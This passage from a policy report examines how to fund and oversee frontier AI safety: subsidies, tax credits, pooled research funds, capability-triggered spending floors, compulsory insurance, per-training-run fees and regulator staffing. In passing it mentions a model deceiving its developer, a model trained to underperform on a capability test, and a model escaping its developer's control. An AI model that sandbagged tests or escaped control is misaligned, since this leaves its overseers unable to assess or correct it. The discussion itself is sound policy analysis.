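Subsidies have equally uneven effects. Jensen and colleagues find that giving a single developer cheap enough compute can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can increase the danger, since the developer may use it to race harder. Subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often reduces safety too. To reduce the risk this way, a government would have to pick the right company, give it an enormous advantage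 and accept that the company might become a monopoly.

### Why developers underfund shared research

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists large upfront costs and spillovers, meaning benefits that go to others, among its reasons for expecting too little safety research. Suppose a new method of detecting whether a model is deceiving its developer would cost $300 million to invent, and each of six developers would gain $100 million from using it. Together they would gain $600 million, twice the cost. But a developer that paid for it alone and published it would lose $200 million. If all six invented it separately and in secret, they would spend $1.8 billion on the same discovery.

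Developers also gain only part of the benefit of safety work. A hospital that avoids an attack because AI models have become easier to control doesn't pay the researchers who made that possible. Competition makes the problem worse, since a developer could have spent the $300 million on a better product. Trout describes a race for market share that pushes developers toward unbalanced research spending.

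The argument is weaker for safeguards for a single product. The developer of the cyber model gains directly from a filter that keeps criminals out, because the filter lets it avoid lawsuits and keep its customers. It has much less reason to fund general research into how models reason or how to test them. If a spending minimum counted both equally, developers could meet it entirely with filters they were going to build anyway.

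### Tax credits, pooled funds and triggers

A tax credit pays part of the cost of safety work and lets the developer decide how much to spend. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent credit for safety and security research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (subject to security redactions), and maintain a public safety framework. The credit would end after ten years unless renewed.

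The credit would reduce a developer's cost for the $300 million method to $225 million, still more than twice its own gain. A developer that cared only about its own profit would not break even unless the credit covered two-thirds of the cost. A 25 percent credit could still persuade developers to carry out projects that already nearly paid for themselves.

The rule about the previous year's spending stops companies from collecting money for what they already did, but it also makes a large temporary increase less attractive. A developer that raised its safety spending from $600 million to $1.2 billion for one urgent year, then cut it to $800 million the next, would get no credit for the $800 million. Qualifying research covers eight areas, including data privacy, bias and how people work with AI, so a company could qualify without doing any research on catastrophic risk. The Treasury and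 the tax authorities would settle the details, perhaps with advice from technical agencies.

Under a pooled fund, the six developers could each pay $50 million toward the method and each gain $100 million. Each would do even better if the others paid and it used the published result, so contributions would probably have to be compulsory. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax would also raise the price of compute, and in the model by Jensen and colleagues, a higher price could either help or hurt.

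A company that pays into a fund can't meet its obligation by relabelling its own product work as safety research. But the fund's managers have to decide what counts, and if the companies control the fund, they may favor projects that help their products. Outside researchers would also need access to the most capable models, which only the companies can provide. The AI Futures Project proposes letting a company meet part or all of its required safety spending by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. That would support independent work without a new agency, although the company could choose a nonprofit whose research it found convenient.

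A spending duty can also be designed to start only when a model reaches a specified capability. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that the government define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would then give any company that passed that point incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. One of their aims is to keep costs low if the danger never appears. A permanent one-third floor would cost the developer with the $12 billion budget $4 billion a year even if its models turned out to be easy to control.

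As with other capability thresholds, a company could avoid the duty by testing less thoroughly. It could also train a model to do badly on the test, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect that by giving the model extra training on the relevant tasks and reviewing the company's research records.

The duty might also begin too late. A company can't hire a large research team and find good projects for it in a few weeks, and Gan's best rules put the most compute into safety at the start of the dangerous period. A legislature could instead set a small permanent floor and raise it at the threshold. For the developer with the $12 billion budget, a permanent floor of 5 percent would be $600 million a year, enough to keep a substantial team at work and find out which methods deserve more money. At the threshold, the floor could rise to 25 percent, or $3 billion.

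## Insurance, reserves and fees for oversight

A spending floor requires a developer to fund safety research, but it doesn't change what a disaster would cost the developer, which can be far less than the harm done. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. It prevents $50 million of expected harm. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders, so the safeguard saves it only $5 million in expected liability. A developer that considered only its own finances would leave the safeguard out.

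A company that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, even if the company is large and profitable. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. To a developer, a safeguard that lowers the chance of a harm by 1 in 10,000 is worth 1/10,000 of the cost of that harm or of everything the developer has to lose, whichever is smaller.

| What the developer has to lose | Saving in expected liability | Does it buy the $20 million safeguard? |
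|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5 million | No |
| $100 billion | $10 million | No |
| $200 billion | $20 million | Exactly balanced |
| $500 billion or more | $50 million | Yes |

Owners also lose their future profits if the company fails, so a valuable company may take more care than its bank balance alone would lead us to expect. In a December 2025 study of insurance for frontier AI, Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it easily. Most of the start-ups probably couldn't, although Trout thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money, based on a valuation of about $60 billion. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to an opinion column in Common Dreams.

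A $500 billion claim would be much harder to meet, because the catastrophe would collapse the developer's share price just when the company needed to raise money. Victims might also have to compete with suppliers for its remaining assets. According to the same column, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable.

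### Reserves and compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before releasing a model. On the figures above, the safeguard would pay for itself only if the minimum were at least $200 billion, which few companies could set aside. A reserve also doesn't bring in an outsider to question the company's decisions. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion.

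Compulsory insurance turns a large, uncertain loss into a yearly bill. Suppose a start-up with $100 million in assets sells the cyber model and puts the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack at 1 in 50. The $5 million identity checks would still prevent $10 million of expected damage, but they would save the start-up only $1 million in expected liability. If the law required it to carry $2 billion of cover and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the checks would cut its premium by about $10 million, and the start-up would adopt them.

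Texas oil and gas production provides some evidence that requiring insurance can reduce harm. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which Trout cites, found that small producers cut their output and did less environmental damage after a state insurance requirement made it harder to escape liabilities through bankruptcy. The requirement had little effect on most large producers.

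Insurance does much less to encourage safeguards against a $500 billion harm. If the developer with $50 billion in assets bought another $20 billion of cover, the safeguard would lower its premium by $2 million. Its total saving would rise from $5 million to $7 million, still only about a third of the safeguard's cost. The insurer, with $20 billion at stake, would have even less reason than the developer to want the safeguard.

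Insurance can also make a company less careful, which economists call moral hazard. In a $10 billion accident, a developer with $50 billion would lose the full $10 billion if it were uninsured, but only its deductible, the part of a loss the customer must pay, if it were fully insured. Compulsory insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer does enough to offset this carelessness.

### Insurers as rule-writers

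Insurers can charge careful customers less, inspect them and refuse to cover those that lack particular controls. Some companies that insure against hacking, for example, require customers to use multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password. If the law requires developers to have insurance, they must meet an insurer's conditions to operate, and a developer that no insurer will cover must stop. Insurers would then decide much of what counts as adequate safety, although their interest is in limiting the claims they expect to pay, which may not cover all the harm.

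Insurers' prices may be a poor measure of a particular model's risk. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. At 8 percent, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. If the chance of a billion-dollar attack is 1 in 2,000, the insurer's expected payout is only $150,000, so nearly all of the premium would cover uncertainty and administration. A developer could save millions by giving the insurer better evidence, even if the model became no safer.

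An insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped keep damaging information hidden. Strict liability would make hiding information less useful, because victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Under negligence, industry custom influences the courts, so a single insurer covering every developer might avoid research that would raise the standard for all its customers. Trout expects such an insurer to bring the worst developers up to the usual level but not necessarily to raise that level.

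### When insurance improves safety

Trout concludes that regulation by insurance has the most potential where a rare, very large accident would harm people who aren't the company's customers. Customers can punish a developer for an unreliable product, but a hospital that never bought the model can't. Trout found that the race for market share, overconfident founders and underfunded shared research contributed more to carelessness among the largest developers than inability to pay did. One company's disaster could also turn the public against all developers, yet each is tempted to let the others pay for caution.

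Whether insurers realize this potential depends on how the legislature designs the requirement.

| Feature | Design that Trout expects to achieve little | Design that Trout favors |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophic risks, including ones insurers usually exclude |
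| Maximum payout | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | A financially strong insurer that the developer doesn't own alone |
| Likely behavior of insurers | Sell policies and wait for claims to reveal the risk | Study the risk beforehand and inspect the developers |

The ban on insuring through a subsidiary matters because the largest technology companies already own insurers that cover only their parent company. A developer that bought coverage from its own insurer wouldn't have its risks judged by anyone outside the company.

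Trout expects the ordinary insurance market to fail if the required cover goes much above $500 million. The developers could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and lend it their engineers. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies pool their money and offer cover together. Either arrangement would probably create a monopoly. The insurer could then fund safety research without competitors copying the results, but a developer it refused would be unable to buy cover elsewhere.

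Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout found studies in which insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increased smaller, more frequent pollution. Cyber insurers stayed profitable in 2017 despite about $3 billion in insured losses from the NotPetya attack. They protected themselves with low coverage limits and many exclusions, and their overall profits don't show that they could tell careful customers from careless ones.

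Insurers did badly when they hadn't thought of a risk. Before September 2001, US commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Such gaps are worrying for AI because new models have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict. Trout suggests requiring insurers to search systematically for new threats.

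Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company didn't fund the study. The study includes a good deal of evidence unfavorable to the insurance business.

### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, US utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, capped liability and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool that is now American Nuclear Insurers. As of 2024, each site had to carry $500 million of private coverage. If damages from an accident exceeded that amount, every operator in the country would have to contribute, bringing the total available to about $16 billion.

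In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for events in which AI causes a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims couldn't sue the businesses that used the model.

Exclusive liability keeps several companies from insuring the same loss and reduces the number of lawsuits. But it also shields a business from liability even if it used the model recklessly. The liability limit keeps premiums affordable. Trout argues that a limit much above $200 billion wouldn't make developers more careful and would only make them do less. In the opening example, $200 billion happens to be the point at which the safeguard pays for itself. But in a $500 billion catastrophe, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $300 billion, and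 commercial insurers could cover only about a tenth of the limit.

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums for those that do badly on inspection. A 1981 analysis of its premiums implied that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's leading study had estimated once in 20,000 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked the record in 1992 and found that the insurers' figure had been more accurate.

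Insurance didn't prevent the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the prospect of paying for one another's accidents hadn't made plant operators supervise one another. After the accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and passes on lessons. An operator must belong to it to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two senior executives lost their jobs as a result. Its influence depends partly on the commission's power to take away a plant's license, and no US agency has an equivalent power over AI developers.

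### Harm that nobody can insure

The Common Dreams column objects that insurance, reserves and compensation funds assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction. The column therefore calls on Congress to require licenses, independent evaluation before release and an enforceable power to pause training. It would still require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms", which makes sense for disasters after which there are still people and courts to settle claims.

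Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed raising the damages for smaller accidents to discourage the largest ones. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $10 million of damage, a court could award far more because the same failure might have been catastrophic. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, replies that such awards might be unconstitutional and that juries would estimate the danger inconsistently. A catastrophe might also happen without a smaller accident first, and developers might decide that spending on good lawyers protects them better than spending on good safeguards.

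Trout instead proposes that the government charge a fee for each large training run. Suppose experts estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a run leads to a $10 trillion disaster. The fee would be $1 billion, and a safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $500 million. The government would insure losses too large for the private market. It already does so informally, since it could hardly refuse to help after a disaster, but it doesn't charge developers for that protection.

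The fee would have to reflect how careful each developer was. The government once charged nuclear operators based on a plant's maximum power, so the fee gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout suggests surveying experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if enough of the others do. The government could leave out a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

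For extinction, the fee could work only as a tax on risk, because nobody would be left afterwards to pay or receive compensation. To set it, officials would have to put a price on everyone's life. Even a well-chosen fee would let any company that could afford it go ahead, so a government that considered some risks unacceptable at any price would also need the power to stop a model.

### A review is worth what the reviewer can do

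The power to examine or stop models is of little use without enough staff. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026) analyzed the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

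The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and might face lawsuits if the model later caused severe harm. Khan thinks this could work for most of what the blueprint covers, but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one. The review would also be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

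A draft House bill from the same month implied a CAISI budget of about $100 million a year. Khan expects scarce experts and secure computing facilities to use up more of it than the tests. As an invented example, if half the budget paid for staff at $500,000 each, the agency could employ ten teams of ten. If each review took a team two months, they could complete 60 a year. If the agency had to pay $1 million each to compete with the developers, it could afford only five teams, which could complete 30 reviews. That would be just enough for six developers each releasing five models a year, but if ten models arrived in the same two months, five would be released unreviewed.

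Khan also warns Congress against overriding state laws before CAISI is ready. The state duties would end immediately, while the tests and expertise meant to replace them could take years to build.

### Who should pay

General taxation keeps the agency's income independent of the companies it examines. But taxpayers then pay for a danger that a few companies create, and a Congress or president who doubts the danger can cut the budget. Fees would cost developers very little. If six developers split $100 million equally, each would pay less than $17 million, or about 0.14 percent of the $12 billion research budget in the earlier example.

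The longest experience with such fees in the United States comes from medicine. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new drugs. The agency agreed to meet deadlines in return, and it hired more reviewers. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

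The effect on safety is less clear. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched up in the two months before a deadline, and that companies later withdrew those drugs for safety reasons more often than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data, and an earlier study by Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005) had found no significant increase in safety withdrawals after the fees began. If there was a problem, it came more from the deadlines than from the source of the money, since a company owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. A drug stays off the market when the FDA misses a deadline, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint the developer could release its model.

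Drug companies have also had a say in how the FDA works. Every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. At first, the agency could spend the money on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring them after approval, a limit that Congress began to relax in 2002. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, so losing them would severely reduce that work. A law on AI fees could avoid some of these problems by fixing the amount for longer and letting the regulator spend it on investigating incidents as well as on reviews before release.

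Developers could also pay private verifiers, whose income would then depend on the companies they judge. If the government ever accredits such firms, ARI would have developers pay the verifiers' fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers. ARI would also limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one developer, but would set the limit according to the size of the market, because a very strict limit wouldn't work in so small an industry. For example, a verifier with only five developers as clients couldn't meet a 10 percent limit without finding other business.

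The fund would stop a developer from withholding payment after a bad report, but the developer could still choose a more lenient verifier next time. In the last phase of ARI's plan, two verifiers would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. This could expose a lenient verifier chosen by the developer, unless the government's verifier was lenient too.

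Khan questions whether private verifiers are necessary. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many companies for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government examiners might start sooner and would be easier to keep independent. Developers' fees could pay their salaries, and no developer could choose its examiner. The government would still have to persuade enough experts to take the job.
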